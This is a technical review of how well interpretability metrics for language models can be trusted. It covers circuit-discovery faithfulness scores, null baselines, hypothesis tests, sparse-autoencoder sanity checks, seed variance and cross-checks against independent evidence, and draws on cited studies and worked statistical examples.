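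A score can pass these tests and still be too imprecise for the comparisons researchers usually want. Chanin trained four variants of one type of SAE, each with three random seeds, and computed 34 scores. Only seven showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the random variation: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one latent and with five, and one part of RAVEL.

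### From compiled programs to natural models

Even in a compiled model, the reference circuit may be incomplete. SIIT penalises computation outside the intended circuit but cannot guarantee that none remains. If an InterpBench model used only its intended circuit, resampling everything else would change no answers and the circuit would score 100% on Q. In one of Geng and colleagues' models, the reference circuit scored 97.8%, while 30 EAP-IG circuits of the same size all scored 100%. Those circuits presumably include something useful that the reference circuit leaves out, but it would be counted as an error when calculating precision.

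Whether a reference circuit is defined by nodes or edges also affects how a metric scores it. InterpBench defines its circuits by nodes. When Geng and colleagues copied only the listed edges into a model that ablates edges, they lost some of the nodes' contributions. To reproduce the original computation, they had to keep every outgoing edge of each node, which expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. Measured against the 30 listed edges, the larger circuit has 100% recall but only 5% precision, even though it is the one that behaves correctly. They could not validate the conversion for an IOI model and left that model out.

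Compiled circuits are also much simpler than natural ones. Khan and colleagues count 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits, or about two per circuit, with a maximum of ten. A metric could do well on these without being tested on the backup heads and negative heads that complicate IOI in GPT-2 small. For circuits found by the four search methods, Geng and colleagues report a misranking rate under resampling of 8.7% on InterpBench and 18.0% on the four tasks in ordinarily trained models. The tasks and candidate circuits also differ, so model type may not explain the whole gap, but the InterpBench rate would have been a poor predictor of the rate in ordinarily trained models.

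Synthetic features have a similar limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a single direction, which may be false for some concepts in language models, and they had to guess how strongly features overlap and co-occur. They describe their benchmark as a lower bound because an SAE that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to succeed on a real model, though one that passes may still fail there. The choice of synthetic features can also change how reliable a metric appears. When Chanin altered how often the features were active and how much their strength varied, SCR's correlation with MCC at 10 latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

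## Random baselines, hypothesis tests and repeated runs

Ordinarily trained models have no known circuit or feature list against which to check a score. A researcher can still find out what score the same procedure gives when the claimed structure is absent. Each null baseline of this kind removes one thing and keeps the rest, so it answers only one doubt:

| Baseline | Doubt it answers |
|---|---|
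| Random circuits of the same size | Would almost any subgraph of this size score as well? |
| Random circuits with the same number of components in each layer | Does the score come only from the layers that the circuit occupies? |
| Components with nearly the same attribution scores | Does it matter which high-scoring components the circuit contains? |
| The same search in a model with random weights | Could the search find such a circuit without any training? |
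| An SAE with random parts that training cannot change | Does a good score require learned features? |

Venkatesh's result on grouped-query attention needs the second baseline, because the random heads came from the middle layers, while the top-ranked heads in two of the Qwen models came from the first layer. A fair comparison would ablate another KV head in the first layer. For the third baseline, a researcher can replace the lowest-ranked components of a circuit with those that just missed the cut-off. If the score stays the same, the evidence supports a claim about the larger group of components but not about the exact ones selected.

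The random-weight baseline needs a score other than faithfulness. A model with random weights cannot do the task, so m(full) − m(empty) is close to zero, and dividing by it makes faithfulness meaningless. Researchers can instead compare how large a circuit must be to reach a given task loss, as Drori did with the nonsense task.

### Why random circuits are easy to beat

In the study of word frequency by Makou and colleagues, all 75 circuits beat all 100 random edge sets of the same size. This test is easy to pass. The circuit they used to set ACDC's tolerance in Pythia-1.4B has 2.6% of the model's 80,581 edges. Copying a token takes at least two heads in sequence, which means a path of three edges from input to output. A random 2.6% of the edges has about a 1 in 57,000 chance (0.026³) of containing any given three-edge path. Almost any method that keeps whole paths would therefore beat random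 edges, even if it picked the wrong paths.

A circuit can fail if its edges don't connect, and Makou and colleagues point out that keeping the edges with the highest attribution scores can leave a disconnected set. At the same circuit sizes, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the larger models, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. A stronger random baseline samples complete paths from input to output until it reaches the required circuit size.

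The number of random sets also limits the conclusion. If a circuit beats all 100 random sets, the 95% upper limit on the share of random sets that would do as well is about 3%. The 75 circuits come from only five models and one task, so they are not 75 independent confirmations. Zhang's study of vision transformers used a harder baseline, comparing a class's circuit with the same number of weights from other classes' circuits.

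### Five tests of a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into formal tests. Each test rejects its null hypothesis if the data would have a probability below 5% under that hypothesis. In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the test does not reject the hypothesis. In the last two, a circuit passes if the test rejects the null hypothesis.

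| Test | Null hypothesis | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit outscores the full model between 40% and 60% of the time | Count the prompts on which it does |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the score no longer depends on the full model's score | Shuffle the pairing of the two scores and compare a general measure of dependence |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, at least 90% of the time | Add random paths to the circuit and use their edges as the irrelevant ones |
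| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Compare it with 100 random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating at most 90% of random circuits | Compare it with 100 random circuits |

The minimality test covers many edges, so it uses a stricter threshold for each one, 5% divided by the number of edges.

Shi and colleagues tested two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. The Tracr circuits fitted the ideal well. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests but failed the equivalence test. The Python documentation circuit passed only the minimality test, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three.

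A pass on the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence if there are few prompts. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 70% of prompts, well outside the permitted range. With 20 prompts, the equivalence test would reject only if the circuit outscored the model on at least 17 or at most 3, so this circuit would pass 89% of the time. With 500 prompts, it would almost always fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores how large the differences are. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half passes.

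The Greater-Than and IOI circuits failed the minimality test. About half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges could be removed without changing its faithfulness, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges had little effect. The documentation circuit passed, although a few of its edges were also dispensable. The irrelevant edges in that small model had effects of almost exactly zero, so even an edge with a tiny effect could exceed them.

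A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. Shi and colleagues sampled complete paths to avoid disconnected edges, and also increased the size of the random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But a random circuit of that size is the full model with a tenth of its edges missing. If each edge had a 90% chance of inclusion, the random circuit would contain all of a given 100 edges only about 3 times in 100,000. The result therefore reflects how much removing random edges harms performance on the task as much as it reflects the quality of the circuit.

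The necessity results depended on where the random edges came from. Ablating any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than ablating the same number of random edges from outside the circuit, but not always more than ablating random edges from anywhere in the model. Under resampling, though not under zero ablation, ablating only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, especially under resampling.

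### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

For SAEs, the equivalent of a random-weight baseline is to train the SAE normally on the activations of a transformer that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

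- the trained model
- a model in which random values replace every weight, with the same mean and variance in each matrix as in the trained model
- the same, but with the trained token vectors and final matrix kept
- the model as it was before training began
- a control that keeps the trained weights but gives every token a new random vector each time it occurs

The main metric was an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can tell from a latent's description whether highlighted tokens activate it. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random models also often had similar reconstruction metrics.

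A likely reason is that a random transformer still treats every occurrence of a word in much the same way, so an SAE can learn latents that are active on a single word and easy to describe. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later latents respond to more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. Entropy therefore distinguished the trained model from the random ones where the interpretability score did not, but it cannot replace that score, because the meaningless control also had high entropy.

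The results also depended on the model's size and on how the researchers randomised it. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier researchers could use such scores to tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones. So the problem is less serious for very small models. Re-randomised weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the weights from before training did, possibly because re-randomising keeps the scale of the trained weights.

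The latents of a trained model may still be meaningful, but a high average score isn't evidence that they describe something the model learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure in the text, in which case an SAE could be describing a random network correctly.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and limited what the SAE could learn. (Korznikov's paper on sparse activations is a separate study.) They compared ordinary SAEs, which learn both the encoder and the decoder (the directions that the latents add), with three baselines:

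- "Frozen decoder" fixes the directions at random values and trains the encoder.
- "Soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.
- "Frozen encoder" fixes the encoder's weights at random values and trains only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The paper's summary compares the baselines with trained SAEs at 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test). These figures come from different baselines. For one type of SAE in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time, the averages over three seeds were:

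| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, with 1 being perfect. No baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder is close on single-latent probing but far behind on causal editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder.

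Which part to freeze also depends on the score. Probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, and two of the three baselines have a trained encoder, so only the frozen-encoder baseline tests whether these scores require one. Its single-latent accuracy is 0.64, where guessing would give 0.50, so it has about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. About 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Random encoders do surprisingly well, but the gap between them and trained encoders is wider than the summary figures suggest.

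The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name implies. A unit vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. A latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with an initially unrelated feature, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a real feature is almost certain to lie outside the permitted region around every starting point, but a latent can still move a long way towards it. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a component of only about 0.31 in a new direction. The probing score fell slightly, to 0.64, and the causal editing score to 0.68, so both kept most of their value under a much tighter limit.

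In layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the causal editing score barely separates a trained SAE from a failed one. One SAE with a frozen decoder failed completely there, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.50, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same type. Since an SAE that represents nothing can come within 0.05 of a trained one, a similar score from a working baseline is weak evidence of whether the trained SAE learned real features.

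Korznikov and colleagues tested whether trained SAEs significantly outperformed each baseline across two models and three layers. The trained SAEs did so in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that the trained SAEs and baselines perform equally well. The interpretability scores came from a single run.

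A second experiment used synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents, with the correct number active. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a sufficiently high cosine similarity to it. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth type, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 43%.

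The recovered features were nearly all among the most common. With the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 7–9% of features account for about 50–59% of all activations, so these SAEs missed most of the features but a smaller share of the activations. In the other version of the experiment, every feature was equally common, so rarity can't explain why features were missed. One SAE type explained about 67% of the variance in that version but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. TopK didn't keep this advantage on the real model, where its frozen baselines again came close to the trained SAE.

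The synthetic features were active independently of one another, unlike those in real networks, and the study did not include transcoders. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines with the same data and settings as any new type of SAE, then comparing the SAE with the baselines on each score separately.

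### How far a score moves when nothing has changed

A gap between a method and its baseline has to be larger than the random variation in the score. Chanin measured part of this variation by evaluating one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single evaluations have to differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

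before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
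| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, success at changing the attribute | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

By this standard, evaluating each model once could not have distinguished Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE from their SAE with a frozen decoder on single-latent probing, where their scores differed by 0.029. The difference was also not significant in their own test over three seeds.

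These thresholds cover only the evaluation, and retraining the SAE adds further variation. In Chanin's comparison of four variants of one SAE type, a different variant came out best with each of the three seeds on several scores, including single-latent sparse probing. If the variants were equally good, three different winners would occur by chance 37.5% of the time, so this result doesn't prove that they are equally good. But a researcher who trained each variant once would have found a winner that changed with another seed. The rank correlation between pairs of scores averaged only 0.08 among these similar SAEs, compared with 0.44 among four SAEs that differed much more.

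Circuit searches have the same problem because they rank components by averages over prompts. Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues which found that gradient-based attribution scores vary greatly between inputs. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the weaker edge ranks higher 41% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this happens about 1% of the time. If the cut-off falls between the two edges, the circuit can change from run to run even when the model and task stay the same.

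Some variation between prompts is systematic. Makou and colleagues also describe work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families linked to the prompt templates. Averaging over more prompts from mixed templates would make the combined circuit more stable but would hide these families. A researcher can check for such families by repeating the search within each template.

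### Different circuits for one computation

More data cannot identify the correct circuit if several are equally good. In another 2025 paper, which Makou and colleagues summarise, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every possible explanation. They found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. Larger networks had far more valid explanations.

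A toy network shows how this can happen. The function "exclusive or" is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Suppose a network has four hidden units and answers 1 when the weighted sum is above 0.5:

| Inputs a, b | a or b (weight +1) | a and b (weight −1) | only a (weight +1) | only b (weight +1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
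| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full network uses both the first two units and the last two. Under zero ablation, the first two alone give the right answer on every input, and so do the last two. These two circuits have the same size and accuracy but share no units. A search could return either one, and repeating it would only show how often it returns each.

Makou and colleagues looked for this in language models. They used ACDC on a copying task with words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixed control group. They ran the search three times for each group and model, sampling new words each time. The circuits for different frequency ranges had different edges, and those for rare words were larger. Many researchers would take these differences as evidence that the model handles rare words with a different mechanism.

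Functional tests did not support that conclusion. Edges found for only one frequency range also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most ranges were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between frequency ranges also showed that the activations were interchangeable. Circuits from repeated runs on the same frequency range differed in structure too, but not in what they computed. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

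A null result is convincing only if the test could have detected a difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue meant copying from the prompt and another meant ignoring the prompt and giving a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the same test then detected differences in both structure and function. For the copying task, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller differences. They did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

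Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This removes edges that a search includes by chance, but the researcher then has to test the combined circuit. If half the runs on the toy network returned the first pair of units and half returned the second, no unit would appear in more than half the runs, and the combined circuit would be empty.

### Equal scores and measured overlap

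Measured overlap can be misleading even when a search returns identical scores on every run. A method may give many heads the same score, often zero, and then have to choose among them to fill a circuit of fixed size. Software commonly breaks such ties by the order in which the heads are stored.

A researcher might compare 20-head circuits for two tasks in a model with 144 heads. If each task gives only 10 heads a nonzero score, the other 10 heads in each circuit must have a score of zero. Suppose 4 of the heads with nonzero scores are the same for both tasks. If the software then adds the same 10 zero-scored heads to both circuits, they share 14 of their 20 heads, or 70%. If it chooses those heads at random, separately for each task, the circuits share 5.6 heads on average, or 28%. Neither figure matches the 40% overlap among the heads with nonzero scores. Sheng and Fu (2026) found that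 randomising the order of equally scored heads lowered the overlap they reported.

The best solution is to leave components with a score of zero out of the circuit. If the circuits must have a fixed size, the researcher can break ties at random many times, report the range of overlaps, and compare it with the overlap of random circuits of the same size.

### How many runs, and which interval

For a comparison with random circuits, the number of draws sets the smallest possible p-value. If b of B random circuits score at least as well as the proposed one, then

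p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

With 19 random circuits, p cannot be below 0.05, and with 99 it cannot be below 0.01. Testing 20 tasks with a Bonferroni correction requires p ≤ 0.0025 for each task, which takes at least 399 random circuits. A thousand is a reasonable default for small models. The report should also include the size of the gap between the tested circuit's score and the random circuits' scores, because a circuit can beat every random circuit by a tiny margin.

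Training runs cost more, so their number is usually the main limit. For n runs with a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends this far on either side:

| Runs | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the interval | 2.48 s | 1.24 s | 0.72 s | 0.47 s |

Five runs is a sensible minimum, because going from three to five halves the width of the confidence interval. Ten or more are necessary if the difference of interest is no larger than s. A result reported as mean ± standard deviation can look far more precise than it is. Korznikov and colleagues give the trained SAE's single-latent probing accuracy as 0.721 ± 0.026 over three seeds. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.66 to 0.79, which includes the average scores of the frozen and soft-frozen decoders.

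A small number of runs also gives little evidence of how stable an edge is. If the search selects an edge in three out of three runs, the 95% lower confidence limit on its selection rate is only 37%. The limit is 55% for five out of five runs and 74% for ten out of ten.

Researchers can estimate variation between prompts with less compute by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of prompts from the original set with replacement, keeping each prompt with its counterpart, and recompute the score. After 10,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the scores gives an interval. If the claim is about which edges belong to the circuit, they have to search for the circuit again on each resample. This is much slower, so only 100 resamples may be practical.

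Researchers should not pool repeated training runs with repeated prompts. Five training runs with 100 prompts each give five observations of the training process, not 500. To compare two methods, researchers should use the same seeds and prompts for both, compute the difference for each seed, and report the 95% interval for the average difference with the individual results.

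## Checking a score against independent evidence

Repeating a measurement with new seeds and prompts makes the score more precise, but every run still uses the same task measure, ablation and units. If one of those choices is poor, many runs can give similar, misleading scores. Detecting this requires evidence that does not depend on the same choices.

### What the score and the check share

Five choices lie behind most scores: the objective, the intervention, the data, the reference circuit, and the basis (the units or axes). Before running a check, a researcher can write down all five for the score and for the check, then count how many they share. Suppose the score is the faithfulness of an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small:

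| Choice | Faithfulness score | Check: new names | Check: overlap with the published circuit | Check: predicted errors of the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Logit difference | Same | Same | Which errors occur |
| Intervention | Activations from other prompts | Same | Same | None |
| Data | Two-name templates | Same templates | Same templates | New kinds of sentence |
| Reference circuit | None | None | Published circuit | None |
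| Basis | Heads | Same | Same | None |
| Choices shared | | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Overlap with the published circuit looks independent because other people found that circuit, but it shares four of the five choices with the score.

The number of shared choices is only a guide, because a single one can be enough to produce agreement. Geng and colleagues compared three faithfulness measures that had different objectives but used the same ablated runs, and sometimes all three ranked the worse circuit higher. A check that shares nothing with the score must also be relevant to the claim. For example, the intact model's errors are good evidence for a proposed circuit only if the circuit predicts them and rival explanations do not.

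### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have a similar problem with personality tests, where two questionnaires may agree only because some people answer "yes" to everything. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two properties, each with at least two methods. Scores have convergent validity if different methods agree about the same property. They have discriminant validity if scores for different properties do not agree too closely, even when they come from the same method.

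Imagine a researcher who scores 40 small transformers for localisation and concentration. One method is ablation: localisation is how few heads can keep 90% of the behaviour, and concentration is the Gini coefficient of the single-head effects. The other method is training: localisation is how few heads the researcher has to train to teach the model a variant of the task, and concentration is the Gini coefficient of the gains from training one head at a time. In every case, a higher score means more localised or more concentrated. These correlations are invented:

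| | Localisation, ablation | Concentration, ablation | Localisation, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, ablation | 0.75 | | |
| Localisation, training | 0.35 | 0.20 | |
| Concentration, training | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The two localisation scores correlate at 0.35 and the two concentration scores at 0.40. Both values are higher than the correlations between different properties measured by different methods (0.20 and 0.25), which is weak evidence of convergent validity. But different properties measured by the same method correlate at 0.75 and 0.70, so each score seems to depend more on its method than on the property it is named after. The scores would pass both tests if the correlations for the same property were 0.70 and all others were about 0.30.

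*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports real figures for a similar comparison. It extracted circuits for six tasks from five models, using EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal designed to conserve attribution from layer to layer. The paper measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

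When the units were heads and MLP layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. These circuits fail Campbell and Fiske's test because they depended more on the choice of method than on the choice of task. When the units were single MLP neurons, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of only 0.16, but overlap between tasks was near zero for almost every pair, so these circuits pass the test.

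### Transfer to new prompts

A claim about a circuit usually covers a whole task, so a circuit found on one set of prompts should work on other prompts for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with 32 variants of four tasks in three models. The variants changed the prompts' complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive) or subject matter (names or single letters).

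For two variants i and j, the paper ran EAP-IG on each, kept 5% of the edges, and calculated

shortfall = faithfulness of circuit j on variant j − faithfulness of circuit i on variant j

Circuit i failed to transfer if the shortfall was larger than a noise level estimated by resampling the test prompts. The results for 136 pairs were:

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
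| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

An entity-binding prompt might place a key in one box and a rose in another, then end with a question about what the first box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

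Only 32% of the pairs transferred both ways, but 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the overall rate mostly reflects that task. The noise level allows for variation between test prompts but not between searches, so two searches on the same variant could return circuits that differ enough to fail the test. Applying the same test to circuits from repeated searches on the same variant would give a null baseline for the failure rate.

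Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that did not transfer.

A circuit that fails on a variant may still be right for the prompts on which the researchers found it. The paper shows how averaging over prompts can hide this. It mixed addition and entity binding in equal parts, then searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B:

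| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both tasks mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit seems to be largely two circuits side by side, although it looks like a single mechanism that handles both tasks. Of its edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 28% in both. Its faithfulness does not reveal this split.

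The paper's remedy is to group prompts with similar attribution scores and search within each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses, which is sensible because the grouping and the search use the same attribution scores.

Transfer tests change the data but keep the same objective, intervention and basis, so a successful transfer is only partly independent of the original score. Gao and colleagues' test was harder because it involved no ablation. They predicted that long lists would make the intact model close its brackets wrongly.

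### Consistency and specificity across tasks

A circuit for a task should also recur across single examples of that task and differ from the circuits for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was every unit that appeared in at least half of the examples. Then

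reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

The specificity gap resembles the net score, but it uses the damage to one task from disrupting other circuits, rather than the damage to other tasks from disrupting one circuit.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap, percentage points |
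|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits were specific but barely consistent. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. High reuse is therefore weak evidence for a task's mechanism, because components that rank highly on every prompt of every task also raise reuse.

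The components common to all six tasks support this reading. Llama-3.2-3B had 17 of them, 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of the heads attended 7.9 times as much to the start-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt, whatever the task.

The gap of 0.7 points may exaggerate how similar the circuits are. Removing several whole MLP layers can ruin a model's performance on everything. If ablating either circuit brings accuracy close to zero, the gap will be close to zero too, even if the circuits differ in important ways. Smaller or partial ablations could reveal a difference.

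Ablating only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Among the neuron circuits, the one for IOI was an exception, since ablating it left accuracy on IOI unchanged. The average gap of 29.4 points therefore does not guarantee that the circuit for a particular task matters.

### Evidence from training

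Most of the checks so far ablate parts of a finished model. Another approach is to measure how sensitive the loss is to a component's weights, and how this changes during training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. (The lead author is not the Wang of the IOI study.)

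The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained model's. The coefficient is

λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε approaches 0

If halving ε shrinks the volume to an eighth, the coefficient λ is 3. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. λ is lower if the weights can change in some directions without affecting the loss. A higher coefficient therefore means the weights must hold more information to achieve the same loss. The refined versions of the coefficient vary the weights of only one head, or measure the loss on only one kind of text.

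The researchers tracked each head's coefficient through training and clustered the resulting curves. The clusters matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had classified separately, using attention patterns and other behaviour. For example, induction heads formed one group, while heads that memorise common token sequences formed others.

They also used the coefficients to predict how two induction heads would differ. The heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. The researchers then ablated each head and examined the tokens where the loss rose most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

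This check removes a whole head instead of making small changes to weights, but it uses the same loss and still treats heads as the units. The evidence for specialisation comes from selected examples for just two heads. The method for estimating the coefficients assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer. The researchers trust the order of the heads more than the coefficients' values. A high coefficient shows that a head's weights hold a lot of information about the text, but not that a particular behaviour depends on that head.

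A 2026 experiment with a toy network gives a counterexample to the stronger claim that changes in the coefficient reveal when a circuit forms. The network compresses several features into two dimensions, and its effective number of dimensions can jump from about 1.8 to 2 during training. Only about a quarter of 20 runs had a clean jump, and in those runs the coefficient was higher at the jump than at random points in training. But it drifted about three times as much in a setting where no jump occurs as in the standard setting.

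This network had no attention heads, and the experiment measured the coefficient for the whole model, so the result doesn't contradict the clustering of heads. But it does mean that using the coefficient as evidence of a new circuit requires a null baseline from runs in which no new circuit forms. Restricted and excluded loss are more specific because they test named frequencies, but using them requires a theory of the mechanism first.

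### Editing and pruning as tests

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether the layers that matter most for a fact are also the best ones to edit to change it. The researchers looked for those layers with causal tracing, which restores activations in a corrupted run, and then edited single layers. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Tracing may still have found where the model retrieves the fact, because the best place to change an output need not be the place that normally produces it.

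Seth and colleagues made similar comparisons with CircuitKIT, their software library for finding and applying circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they removed the 30% of heads and MLP layers that each method ranked lowest, then measured accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unpruned model scored 75.5%.

| Ranking method | Type | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated change in loss) | Not circuit-based | 102.7% |
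| IBCircuit (learned masks) | Circuit | 98.6% |
| EAP-GP (EAP with an adaptive path) | Circuit | 92.7% |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6% |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% |
| Random | Control | 51.9% |
| CD-T (splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts) | Circuit | 50.2% |
| Size of weights | Not circuit-based | 50.1% |

Keeping 50% of the accuracy means that about 38% of answers are correct, whereas tossing a coin would keep 66% of the accuracy. EAP-IG therefore did worse than guessing, and a standard method that uses no circuit did best.

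Across ten ranking methods, faithfulness under patching had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the accuracy the model kept after its lowest-ranked 30% of components were set to zero. The disagreement is partly due to the different ablations. Setting those components to zero is a zero ablation of everything outside a circuit that holds the other 70%, while patching uses activations from counterpart prompts. The figure also comes from one model, one task and one seed, and Seth and colleagues report that the sign of the correlation changes across tasks.

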